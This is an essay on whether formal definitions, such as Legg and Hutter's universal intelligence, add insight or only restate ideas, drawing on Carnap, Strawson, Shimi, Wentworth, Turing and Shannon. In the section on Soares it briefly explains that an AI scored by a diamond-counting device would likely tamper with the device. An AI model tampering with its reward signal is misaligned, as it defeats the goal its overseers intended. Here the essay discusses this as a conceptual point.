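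The advantage is therefore real but moderate. Grove and colleagues found it across tasks and levels of experience among the judges. They also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, as one would expect if impressions from interviews distract people. But the comparisons do not show why rules are more accurate. A rule may be more accurate because it excludes distractions, or because researchers have fitted its weights to the data better than any person could by experience.

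It is also unclear how far this evidence applies to defining concepts. The Goldberg rule predicts a diagnosis without explaining what psychosis is. Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge that the main purpose of such rules is not to form concepts, and offer them only as an analogy to Carnap's explication. The analogy works best for the economist Orley Ashenfelter's formula for red Bordeaux. Wine lovers already believed that the best vintages come from warm, dry summers after wet weather early in the year. Ashenfelter's formula uses the summer temperature, the rain at harvest time and the rainfall of the previous winter, and it forecasts the price of mature wine much better than the prices of the young wines do. Like universal intelligence, it adds weights that the informal idea lacked. Ashenfelter could check his weights against the prices that buyers eventually paid, but Legg and Hutter had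 no record of agents' true intelligence and had to argue for theirs from Occam's razor. Nor can anyone apply their formula mechanically, because no program can compute it.

Hempel's derivation that any evidence confirms any hypothesis better supports Dutilh Novaes's view. Each step follows by rule from principles that look harmless, and someone relying on common sense would probably have stopped before reaching the conclusion.

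### Hutter's stand-in for intelligence

Hutter argued in 2012 that his own field, AI, had no agreed account of what intelligence is, and that this had held up progress and led to endless circular arguments. He thought a formal measure would give researchers a common target and let them compare approaches objectively. He said that formalising vague concepts had usually brought great advances in the past, citing sets, energy, temperature and infinity. He concluded that researchers should study "the best available formal proxy" even if no definition can capture everything people mean by intelligence, and even if some aspects, perhaps consciousness, can never be formally defined.

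Hutter's conclusion does not require the formula to match the everyday concept perfectly, so a critic cannot refute it just by naming something the formula leaves out. He also answered the objection that intelligence is too complicated for a simple definition. Repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant can produce intricate patterns known as fractals, so a simple formula can have very complicated consequences. However, this does not show whether the same is true of intelligence.

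Hutter's historical premise is weaker than it looks, because he listed only successes. To know how often formalising a concept brings an advance, we would also have to count the failures, such as the psychological quantities that Carnap said researchers had defined exactly and then abandoned. The lack of an agreed definition also seems to have been a less serious obstacle than Hutter thought. AI systems have improved enormously since 2012, even though researchers still disagree about what intelligence is. Better evidence comes from what people have built with the theory. Hutter reported that a program approximating AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The program's designers got a method from the theory, even if a skilled human would find the games easy.

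### What unlimited computing power would not solve

Nate Soares put forward the fifth argument in 2015 to explain the research strategy of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he led and which studies how to make advanced AI safe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer with unlimited speed and memory would remove every practical obstacle to solving a problem by program.
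2. If people still could not say how to program it, they would probably be "missing some important conceptual tools".
3. Working out a formal solution for the unlimited computer supplies these tools, and they remain useful on real computers.
4. It is therefore worth formalising a problem even if nobody will ever run the solution.

His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the step before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from another. He concluded that no machine could play chess and that a person must be hiding inside. There was a person inside, but in 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, given enough time. It would list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so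 on until every line of play ended in a win, loss or draw. Then it would work backwards, counting a position as won if the computer is to move and at least one move leads to a won position, or if the opponent is to move and every reply leads to one.

Shannon's method shows where Poe went wrong. The machine can follow a fixed procedure that covers every move its opponent might make, so it does not need to know which one the opponent will choose. No real computer can examine every line of play in chess, so the programmers of Deep Blue, which appeared more than four decades after Shannon's paper, relied on approximations. They still needed the idea of searching back through a tree of possible games, and somebody with only Poe's understanding would not have known what to approximate.

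Soares similarly argued that, although nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, people who know probability theory can predict where a real one will fail. For instance, a program that gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero can never learn that the hypothesis is true, because updating on evidence multiplies the old probability by some number, and the result is always zero.

Legg and Hutter's work has the same role in Soares's argument as Shannon's. With unlimited computing power, AIXI's method would solve any problem in which the environment provides a score. Soares then asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method does not help, because it uses only the output of each program that might be its environment. It can calculate what score a program would produce after a certain series of actions, but it cannot count the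 carbon atoms inside the program. If the programmers have some other device score the diamonds, the plan with the highest score will probably be to tamper with that device. Trying to write the program shows that "achieving goals" is different from "earning reward", though the two sound much the same. For anyone who had not noticed the difference, working with the formal definition has given an insight into the informal one.

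The chess example is an imperfect parallel, though, because chess already had exact rules. Shannon only had to find a method for playing it, whereas Legg and Hutter first had to decide what they were defining. The history of probability is a closer parallel. Soares, writing for MIRI, described how philosophers and mathematicians spent hundreds of years trying to formalise uncertainty and repeatedly ran into paradoxes before Kolmogorov succeeded. He meant this as encouragement, but it also shows that people can formalise a concept badly for a long time.

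On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *MIRI's Approach* objected that if a problem still looks impossible with unlimited computing power, perhaps the assumptions behind it are wrong. In that case, researchers should drop the problem as stated rather than look for missing concepts. Soares conceded that researchers had made neural networks useful by trial and error, without a theory of why they worked. He argues that formal understanding makes systems more reliable, which can be true even if much progress happens without it. He also reported that the founders of Google DeepMind had counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI, though their opinion is hardly independent because Legg was one of them.

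### What the defenders' arguments predict

If Carnap is right, people should be able to use a formal concept to make claims that observations could refute. For universal intelligence, one such claim might be a law connecting an agent's approximate score with something researchers can measure separately, such as how quickly the agent learns an unfamiliar game.

If Suppes's argument is right, formalising a disputed claim will reveal a premise that at least one side was already relying on, without noticing, in its informal reasoning. Legg and Hutter's formula explicitly gives more weight to simpler environments, but someone who had never preferred simple environments would not discover a hidden assumption of their own by reading it.

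The defenders differ on whether independent formalisations should agree. Suppes's hope for objectivity suggests that they should, as the two versions of quantum mechanics did, or at least that people should be able to identify the assumption on which they differ. Carnap's approach allows several good explicata for different purposes. Hutter can also accept rival measures of intelligence, but to call one the best available, he needs a way to compare them that doesn't assume his own measure.

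The views of Dutilh Novaes and Soares imply the most demanding prediction, that people who use the formal version will correct mistakes or find methods they would otherwise have missed. Confirming it requires cases where informal discussion had already gone wrong or stalled, as Poe's reasoning about chess had, and the formal work fixed the problem.

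## The case that formalisation only restates

Sceptics think that successes like Shannon's chess method are rare, and that people learn nothing new from a typical formal definition. They make at least three complaints, which people often confuse. One is that the mathematics yields only what the researcher put into it. Another is that symbols lend authority to an ordinary idea without adding content. A third is that researchers start to study their formula and forget the concept it was meant to clarify. A definition can deserve one of these complaints and not the others. For example, it may lead to a theorem that surprises everyone but concerns a formula that has little to do with what people wanted to understand.

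### Choosing the model to fit the conclusion

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026), who researches the risks of advanced AI, makes the first complaint about economics. He describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated world onto about ten numbers and a few equations. Choosing what to keep is the hard part, and solving the equations is fairly easy. He grants that in the best case the mathematics leads to new insights, but he thinks economists quite commonly reach an interesting conclusion by intuition and then select assumptions and a model that produce it. Even if the conclusion is true and the assumptions are sensible, the mathematics matters less than it seems to, because an economist with different intuitions could have found another model with another conclusion.

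One of his examples is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour and types twice as fast as her secretary. An hour of the secretary's typing saves her half an hour, so it is worth up to $100 to her. Some economists use the same reasoning to argue that people will still have useful work when AI systems outperform them at every task. Kulveit objects that the argument relies on the lawyer being unable to type and practise law at the same time. An AI system can do both by starting a second copy of itself. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and types twice as fast as the secretary, nobody will pay the secretary more than 50 cents an hour. The principle is true in both cases, but in the second the secretary gains very little from trade. How much the secretary gains depends on an assumption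 about copying that economists had no reason to state when all workers were human.

Kulveit also gives a rough calculation for a forecast that relies on the usual answers to ten questions, any of which could reverse its result. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This treats the questions as independent, which they rarely are, but it shows that a correct derivation does little to guarantee a correct forecast.

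A more general form of the complaint can be made about all deduction. On one natural account, a statement is informative because it rules out possibilities, as "it is raining" rules out dry weather. Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked out a theory of this kind in the early 1950s. But if a conclusion follows from some premises, the premises already rule out everything the conclusion does. Deriving it seems to add nothing, so nobody would learn anything from a proof of even the hardest theorem in mathematics. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this "the scandal of deduction".

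The obvious reply is that people do not know everything that follows from what they believe. Suppose three voters rank three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Someone could know all three rankings and fully understand majority voting, and still expect the group to have a favourite.

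The cycle also lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the result. If the group first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. Ordinary opinions can produce a cycle. Each voter can rank three options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations for three voters, and 12 of these produce a cycle.

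Hintikka explained that deduction can be informative because people can regard something as possible when it is contradictory, if the contradiction only emerges after many steps. A proof that exposes the contradiction removes a possibility they had taken seriously. He gave a measure of this informativeness for logic that deals with relations and with words such as "every" and "some", but the measure is zero for arguments that need only "and", "or" and "not". The case of the three voters involves so few comparisons that it could be written in that form, so his theory doesn't explain why it surprises people. The surprise probably has to do with the effort of putting the facts together.

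The voting example shows that a derivation can be informative, but it does not fully answer Kulveit. Anyone who presents the cycle has chosen the three rankings to produce it. That does no harm, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that consistent voters always produce a consistent majority. But an economist who forecasts wages needs a model that resembles the actual world in the respects that matter, and no derivation can establish that it does. Kulveit's complaint is therefore much stronger against models used for prediction than against models used to refute a general claim.

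A researcher who suspects that one thing affects another can also check this intuition with a model, by defining both exactly and seeing whether the effect follows. If it does not, the intuition probably needs more work. The intuition may still be wrong even when the effect follows, and the result means very little if the researcher kept adjusting the assumptions until the effect appeared. With enough freedom to adjust them, a researcher can always produce the effect, just as economists can find a utility function to fit any behaviour.

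Legg and Hutter's checks on their measure of intelligence may only restate what they already believed. They showed that it ranks a general learner above Deep Blue, but they already believed a narrow chess program has little intelligence and had built the measure to reward breadth. A different ranking would have been a reason to change the formula. The theorems about AIXI are better evidence that the mathematics added something, because nobody could have derived them from the verbal definition alone.

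### Whether the symbols add anything but authority

In June 2007, readers of a machine learning blog argued over Legg and Hutter's definition. One complained that it contained no insight, left "reward" undefined, and used Greek letters and references to other areas of mathematics to no purpose. Another thought it was a step backwards because the real problem was how to measure performance, and the definition also required someone to decide when two environments were different enough to count separately.

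Some experimental evidence suggests that mathematics impresses people who cannot judge it. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. He gave one abstract an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not, so the effect seems to depend on readers who take the mathematics on trust. Eriksson tested only a meaningless equation, so his result does not show how often genuine equations add nothing.

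Authority can also come from a name. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) accused his fellow AI researchers of "wishful mnemonics", which means naming part of a program after the ability they hope it has. Ireson-Paine, summarising the paper, lists "theorem" and "understand" among these names. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understands. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a well-known early program that only solved puzzles, had caused needless excitement. He ended by saying he was sure that other fields had equally bad faults.

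We can likewise rename universal intelligence "simplicity-weighted reward". The theorems about AIXI still hold, because they don't depend on the name. But "AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible" becomes "AIXI has the highest simplicity-weighted reward possible", which sounds much less impressive. To justify the first statement, we need an argument that simplicity-weighted reward is intelligence, and that argument can't come from the equation.

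Legg and Hutter agree that "simply coming up with an equation is not enough" and that one must also argue that it describes intelligence in a sense reasonable for machines. They offer three reasons to think theirs does: they built it piece by piece from experts' definitions, it ranks simple agents sensibly, and agents with very high scores have powerful optimality properties. The optimality properties show that a high score is worth having, but they are weaker evidence that the score measures what people meant by intelligence.

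The economist Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize for mathematical work on growth, described a similar fault in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He argued that good mathematical theory ties each word closely to a symbol, and each symbol to something people can observe. In Robert Solow's 1956 model of economic growth, for example, "capital" was a variable in the equations, but it also referred to machines and buildings and to figures in the national accounts. "Mathiness" looks like this kind of theory but leaves the connections loose. An author can then prove something about a symbol and use the same word to make a claim about the world that the proof does not support. Romer thought some economists used such papers to defend positions they held for reasons of academic politics.

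Legg and Hutter meet half of Romer's standard. They connect the word "intelligence" tightly to a formula, but nobody can compute it, so the formula's connection to anything observable is still weak.

Legg and Hutter reported two common criticisms of their mathematical definition of intelligence from their talks and conference posters. The most common was that the definition was obviously wrong, or contained nothing but a few equations. They complained that nobody who said this could explain what was wrong. The second most common was that the definition was obviously right and everybody already knew it. They thought people said this because they seemed to have only described reinforcement learning. They conceded that for someone who already considers reinforcement learning the most general way to describe AI, adding Occam's razor and some complexity theory leads fairly directly to the formula.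 But they replied that not everybody holds that view, and that nobody had combined these ideas in that way before.

Both groups of critics may be right, because a definition can be obvious to specialists in reinforcement learning and still miss what everyone else means by intelligence. The concession is useful because it shows which people would find the formula close to a restatement. A psychologist who had never thought of goals as rewards would find more in it to learn, or to reject.

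The exact definition let Legg and Hutter answer two objections that their verbal definition leaves open, which is better evidence that it adds content. In the blog discussion, Legg replied that any two different programs count as different environments, so nobody has to judge how different they are. Somebody else had joked that if the reward were age, stones would be very intelligent. Legg answered that no one gets to pick the reward, because the measure covers all computable environments with limited rewards. An environment can separate clever agents from stupid ones only if the reward depends on what the agent does, and every agent does well in one that rewards age.

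The most interesting of these objections came from the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if all possible problems count equally, every method does equally well on average. Suppose an agent sees the digits 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next is 1 or 0. If the sequences 111 and 110 count equally, guessing 1 is no better than guessing 0, and the same is true after any other starting digits. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded that no agent could be universally intelligent.

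Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply because their measure does not count all environments equally. If 111 counts for more because it is simpler, an agent that continues the pattern does better. They could not have answered Edmonds with their verbal definition, since "a wide range of environments" does not specify how to weight them. With equal weights, the idea of a generally intelligent agent could stop making sense, so someone who thinks that some agents are better than others at problems in general needs a reason to count some problems for more. This is an insight for anyone who had regarded the weighting as a technical detail.

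Legg and Hutter's other replies depend less on the formula. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter said that if such a machine succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so. John Searle argued that a system could give all the right answers in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Legg and Hutter answered that understanding either affects an agent's performance, in which case their measure partly captures it, or makes no measurable difference, in which case it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines. They said the same about consciousness, emotion and creativity. All these replies follow from their decision to judge agents by success alone, which they had made and defended in words. The formula expresses that decision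 in symbols, and critics who reject the decision do not need to read the formula.

### Studying the formula and forgetting the concept

Adam Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science and moved into AI safety research, made the third complaint partly about himself. His post *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) is about "deconfusion", the work of making a confused concept clear enough to reason about. It describes a researcher who finds that an informal argument fails, misses the security of mathematics, and rushes to write down a formula. The researcher then studies the formula's properties without having properly checked whether it fits the concept. Shimi calls this obsessive formalisation.

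His own example concerns goal-directedness, or how far a system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. A chess program seems to have a good deal of it and a falling stone none. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, which he wrote earlier the same year, he imagined knowing everything that a system would do in each of a finite set of environments. For every possible goal he then defined four numbers:

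- how complex the goal is;
- how often the system reaches it, with a correction for goals that are easy to reach by acting at random;
- how quickly the system reaches it, compared with the best possible strategy;
- how well the assumption that the system pursues this goal explains its actions.

Shimi had first presented this as a definition of goal-directedness. In a revised version he called the numbers "sufficient statistics", a term for a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some question. For example, the numbers of heads and tails are as useful for estimating a coin's bias as the full list of tosses. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that Shimi had not shown that the numbers captured everything relevant about a system's behaviour. He also asked why the formulas used averages and maximums, when weighted averages or logarithms looked just as reasonable.

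Wentworth then found an error in the measure of how well a goal explains a system's actions. The measure used the value of each action for reaching the goal. Adding the same constant to all of these values doesn't change which actions are better, or by how much, but it changed the score. As a simplified example, suppose the best action has a value of 10, the system picks one with a value of 8, and we express the shortfall as a fraction of the best value. The shortfall is 20%. If we add 90 to both values, they become 100 and 98, and the shortfall is 2%. The goal now seems to explain the system's behaviour much better, although neither the goal nor the behaviour has changed.

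Wentworth argued that if several non-equivalent formulas seem to be equally good versions of a concept, then people do not yet understand the concept well enough to measure it, and each formula is only a proxy. Shimi at first defended his numbers as a productive starting point that would lead to more concrete questions, but he agreed with Wentworth after a private conversation. He compared the arguments for a formalisation to a set of equations and the formalisation to a solution. If the equations have many solutions, presenting one as the only solution is misleading.

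Shimi's failure is evidence for both sides. He mistook a formula for the concept, as the sceptics would expect. But Wentworth could identify the error precisely only because there was a formula to which he could add a constant. Legg and Hutter had hoped for such precise criticism when they wrote that critics of a precise definition have no excuse for being vague.

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who also taught philosophy at MIT, made a broader attack in *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics upon Philosophy* (1991). He thought many philosophers imitated how mathematicians present their results, with definitions, axioms and proofs, and mistook this for how mathematicians discover them. He also argued that the two subjects use definitions differently. A mathematician can begin with a definition, whereas philosophers search for one and would have nothing left to argue about if they found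 it. On this view, a philosopher who begins with an exact definition of the mind looks rigorous but has skipped the enquiry.

Rota's argument is effective against people who treat their first definition as final. It is weaker against those who propose a definition to see where it fails, as Shimi could do with the help of Wentworth's criticism. Carnap himself complained about philosophers who skip the informal clarification, though one might expect him to be a target of Rota's argument.

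Researchers can use a formal measure routinely while misunderstanding the concept behind it. Many report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. Ronald Fisher recommended it as a guide to further experiments, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule for deciding between two hypotheses. Textbooks merged the two methods into a routine that none of the three had advocated. In 2002 Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed psychologists at German universities a result with a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about its meaning, including that it gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. Every student accepted at least one of the statements, as did about 90% of the lecturers and 80% of those who taught statistics. The formula is sound, but many of its users wrongly believe that it answers the question they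 started with.

Shimi recommends several precautions:

- Distrust the feeling of certainty that a clean formula produces.
- Imagine that the formula has turned out to be wrong, and look for the reason. Shimi searched for cases in which his later measure could hardly tell a goal from its opposite.
- Stay informal for a while. Lists of things that do and do not fall under the concept help, as does explaining it without any mathematics.
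- Begin with one practical use of the concept, work out what that use requires, and only later try to unify the versions for different uses. A comment on the post recommends at least three uses, as unlike each other as possible.
- Build several simple models that contradict each other, so that it becomes impossible to pick one without further thought.

Carnap had asked for such lists of examples in 1950. The advice about contradictory models would have been useful for universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter worked out only one scheme of weights in detail. A rival scheme would have shown which of their rankings depended on the choice of weights.

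The other trap Shimi describes is judging a formalisation by the standards of pure mathematics. This leads people to want advanced techniques, elegance and the greatest possible generality, although clarifying a concept usually takes only basic tools such as graphs and probabilities. An elegant formula that leaves out an important detail is worse than a clumsy one that includes it. Legg and Hutter were proud that their definition was elegant and very general, but by Shimi's argument neither quality shows that it is accurate.

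Shimi wrote his warnings for people who, like him, are drawn to mathematics. He thought the warnings could harm philosophers and social scientists other than economists, who already distrust formulas and so avoid some of the mistakes he describes. He advises these readers to build more mathematical models. His only evidence is his own experience and that of a few colleagues. Still, his advice fits the errors described here, since an economist who picks a model to suit a conclusion and a voter who assumes that every majority has a favourite need opposite corrections.

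## The case that formalisation changes the subject

Strawson doubted that an exact concept is about the same thing as the everyday concept it replaces. If he was right, even a surprising theorem about universal intelligence would not help someone who wanted to understand intelligence. This objection differs from the charge that a formula contains nothing new, which a sceptic can make while accepting that the formula is about intelligence.

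### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

Strawson published his objection in 1963, in a volume of essays on Carnap's philosophy that also contains Carnap's replies. He thought that typical philosophical problems come from everyday concepts, such as knowledge, cause or free choice, which people apply easily until they reflect on them. He compared offering such people an exact scientific concept to hearing someone sigh that they wish they understood the human heart and handing them a physiology textbook, which may be accurate but is about a different subject.

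Someone might wonder whether Deep Blue was intelligent, because it beat the world champion but did not seem to know that it was playing. Legg and Hutter can answer that Deep Blue scores very low on their measure. The person may well remain puzzled, because they were asking whether winning without awareness counts as intelligence, and awareness is not part of the measure.

Strawson allowed that an exact concept could sometimes help with a puzzle about an ordinary one. But somebody would then have to explain where the two concepts agree and differ, which would require an accurate description of the ordinary concept. Strawson thought philosophers should be giving such descriptions anyway.

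Carnap replied that a language is a tool, and compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some tasks. A bacteriologist uses a microtome to cut very thin slices for a microscope, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. In the same way, people can solve a puzzle by using a better concept in the contexts where the old one caused trouble. Carnap accepted that descriptions of ordinary usage, such as Strawson's, could help with the informal clarification that comes before formalisation.

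The comparison is convincing only if the new tool does what people wanted the old one to do. An engineer who asks whether a program is intelligent may want to know if it will cope with unfamiliar tasks, and a measure like Legg and Hutter's is at least meant to measure that. But Strawson's objection still applies when someone asks because they wonder whether the program understands anything.

Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise is a good test, because it puzzles people who have no interest in science. The tortoise has a head start, and each time Achilles reaches where it was, it has moved on a little. Zeno concluded that Achilles never catches it. If the head start is 100 metres, and Achilles runs at 10 metres per second and the tortoise at 1, Achilles needs 10 seconds for the first stage, 1 for the second, 0.1 for the third, and so on. Mathematicians define the sum of an infinite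 series like this as the number that the running totals approach, which here is 11⅑ seconds. "It never ends" can mean that there is no last stage or that the chase takes forever, and the definition shows how a chase with no last stage can still take only 11⅑ seconds.

The exact concept therefore helps with the ordinary puzzle, but it does so because somebody can point to the ambiguity in "never ends", as Strawson said they would have to. Aristotle had distinguished the infinitely long from the infinitely divisible without any theory of series, so careful description had already produced part of the solution.

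### The paradox of adequate formalisation

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that the sceptics' complaint and Strawson's are two sides of one problem, which they call the paradox of adequate formalisation. A formal version of a concept has to match the concept to count as a formalisation of it, but it should also reveal something that the concept did not. If it matches perfectly, it seems to add nothing, and if it adds something, it seems to have departed from the concept.

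They trace it to the paradox of analysis, which the American philosopher C. H. Langford named in a 1942 essay on G. E. Moore. Suppose a philosopher analyses "brother" as "male sibling". If the two expressions mean the same thing, "a brother is a male sibling" should be no more informative than "a brother is a brother". If they differ in meaning, the analysis is wrong. So no analysis could be both correct and informative.

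Carnap knew of Langford's essay and Moore's reply to it. He denied that the old and exact concepts must be identical and asked only that they be similar. Dutilh Novaes and Reck agree, and go further by arguing that a fruitful explication needs a mismatch, because we can learn something new from the exact concept only where it differs from the old one. The zoologists' piscis was fruitful because it grouped animals differently from "fish". But Dutilh Novaes and Reck think some of the difficulty remains. An exact concept must still be similar enough to the old one to justify calling piscis a replacement for "fish" rather than for "tree", and Carnap never specified how similar.

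However, the claim that new knowledge requires a mismatch between the formal and ordinary concepts seems too strong. Condorcet's voting cycle follows from majority rule as people ordinarily understand it, and it still surprises them. A formal concept can be informative because it classifies some cases differently from the ordinary one, or because it classifies every case the same way but has consequences that nobody had worked out. Strawson's objection applies only when the classifications differ, so the paradox can be avoided.

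One way to check for a mismatch is to look for cases that the formal concept wrongly includes or leaves out. Another is to state in advance a condition that every acceptable definition must meet. The logician Alfred Tarski did this for truth in 1933. He required any definition to imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of the language. A definition that fails this condition is about something other than truth. Intelligence researchers have no condition as widely accepted and as demanding.

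Critics who say a definition has changed the subject need to explain what the subject was. In 1990 the philosopher John Etchemendy argued that Tarski's definition of logical consequence (what follows from what) fails to capture the intuitive notion. Dutilh Novaes and Reck complain that he never made clear what the intuitive notion is, and that this hindered the later debate.

### Concepts with only one exact version

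An exact concept can hardly change the subject if the everyday one allows only one exact version. The area of a circle is an example. People agree on the area of a triangle, and that a shape inside another has no more area than the outer one. For a circle of radius 1, a regular 96-sided polygon that just fits inside has an area of about 3.139, and one that just fits around it about 3.143. Adding more sides brings the two areas as close together as anyone likes, and π is the only number that always lies between them. Anyone who accepts the two assumptions therefore has to accept π as the area.

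Computability is the strongest case among more complicated concepts. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given statement of elementary logic is valid. Someone who found such a method would only have to show it to others, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of "method". Until the 1930s people had only the informal idea of a procedure that a person can follow without ingenuity.

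Three people made this idea precise in 1936. Church used his own notation for functions and a class of functions that logicians had built up from simple arithmetic. Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Emil Post, who had not seen Turing's paper, imagined a worker who walks along a row of boxes and marks or clears them, following a fixed list of instructions. All these definitions cover the same functions.

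Turing reached his definition by analysing what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost exactly alike. They can take in only a few squares at a time, which is why they have to tick off the digits to tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. They also have a limited number of states of mind that affect their next step. Longer operations break down into small steps, and a simple machine can imitate each step and therefore the whole calculation.

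Agreement between the definitions did not convince everyone. Kurt Gödel rejected Church's proposal at first, but Turing's analysis persuaded him. Post objected when Church called the result a definition. He thought it was closer to a discovery about the limits of human calculation, and that calling it a definition would discourage people from testing it further. Carnap held that an explication cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory. But on Post's view, somebody could show this one to be wrong by finding a procedure that people can follow and Turing's machines cannot.

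In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel described a way of proving that an exact concept matches an informal one. It works like the polygons around the circle, and philosophers now call it a squeezing argument. Kreisel applied it to valid arguments in elementary logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some":

1. Every argument that people can prove with the standard rules is valid in the informal sense, because each rule is plainly valid.
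2. Every argument that is valid in the informal sense has no counterexample among mathematical structures, because such a counterexample would show that it is invalid.
3. Every argument with no counterexample among mathematical structures can be proved with the standard rules. Gödel proved this in 1929.

The informal concept lies between two exact ones, and Gödel's theorem shows that the two cover the same arguments, so the informal concept must cover them too. Reaching this conclusion requires accepting the first two steps, but not defining the informal concept.

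A similar argument can be made for computability. A person with enough time and paper could carry out by hand whatever a Turing machine does, so everything the machine computes is computable in the informal sense. In the other direction, whatever a person can compute by following rules stays within limits that Turing described, and he showed that a machine can do anything within those limits. The weakest step is the claim that people following rules never exceed the limits. It is very plausible, but mathematics alone cannot prove it because it is a claim about people.

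The philosopher Peter Smith argues that squeezing arguments work only for concepts that people have already made more precise. For instance, anyone who accepts the argument about computability has agreed to ignore how long a calculation takes. A function counts as computable even if calculating it would take longer than the age of the universe, although few people would call that a method for getting an answer. The agreement between Church, Turing and Post therefore shows that the more precise concept has one exact version, but the looser everyday word could have others.

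A squeezing argument is of little use for defining intelligence. The principle that an agent is more intelligent if it does better in every environment does not rank P and Q, the agents in the toy case, because each did better in one of the two environments. The same is probably true of most pairs of agents, and to rank them somebody has to decide how much each environment counts.

### Why correlation is a poor measure of information

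The squeezing argument sets a high standard for a definition. A lower standard is to have a good reason for choosing one formula over the others that would fit people's intuitions. John Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* explores this with an invented story. Early in the twentieth century, people want to measure how much information one quantity carries about another. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient. It is 0 if there is no information and 1 if one quantity reveals everything about the other, it is the same in both directions, and it is easy to calculate. Engineers then design a secure military radio so that the signals an enemy can observe have zero correlation with the secret messages, but the enemy reads the messages anyway.

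For example, let X be a secret order, which is −1 for "retreat", 0 for "stay" or 1 for "advance", with equal chances. The enemy sees only Y, which is 1 if the roads are busy and 0 if they are quiet. The roads are busy only when the army moves, so Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is 0 if the average of X × Y equals the average of X times the average of Y. Here X × Y equals X³, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances, so its average is 0. The average of X is also 0, so the correlation is 0. Yet an enemy who sees quiet roads knows that the army is staying.

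In the story, Claude Shannon, a researcher at Bell Labs, solves the problem with a different measure, mutual information. It is the average number of bits people save when they send X to someone who already knows Y. With three equally likely orders, sending X takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits on average. The roads are quiet a third of the time, and a receiver who knows Y then needs no more bits. The other two thirds of the time the roads are busy, and the receiver needs one more bit to distinguish "retreat" from "advance". That averages about 0.667 bits, so knowing Y saves about 0.918 bits.

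*Mutual information sees what correlation can’t* (2026) explains that Pearson's coefficient picks up only linear, or straight-line, relationships. The engineers could also require zero correlation between various functions of X and Y, such as X² and sin Y, but they would need a long list and might still miss a relationship. Wentworth calls correlation a proxy for information, whereas mutual information is a true definition. A proxy tends to fail when somebody has an incentive to find cases where it differs from what it stands for, and a military enemy has a strong incentive to do so.

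The two formulas are equally rigorous, but mutual information is better because people know what it counts and can therefore predict where it will apply. *Math That Clicks* similarly advises that "the concept should jump out of the math". A reader should be able to recognise the concept from the formula without seeing its name. Universal intelligence partly passes this test. A reader could recognise the formula as a measure of general competence, but could not work out from it why those particular weights are right.

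Even mutual information does not capture everything that people mean by "information". Shannon set aside the meaning of messages because it made no difference to the engineering problem. By his measure, random letters carry about 4.7 bits each, while he later estimated that ordinary English carries roughly 1 bit per letter. A page of random letters therefore contains far more information than a page of a newspaper, although nobody learns anything from reading the random page.

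Mutual information also ignores how hard it is to extract what a signal contains. The mutual information between an encrypted message and its original is often high, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original. People rely on such encryption because no real eavesdropper has that much computing power. Requiring zero mutual information would rule out most of the ciphers that protect bank transfers.

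Purpose matters in simpler cases too. Suppose someone has to guess a whole number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives them 1 bit of information, and so does learning whether it is above 5. With no clue, their best guess is off by 2.5 on average. The odd-or-even clue reduces this only to 2.4, while the high-or-low clue reduces it to 1.2. If they only need to be close, the high-or-low clue is much more useful, although both clues contain the same number of bits.

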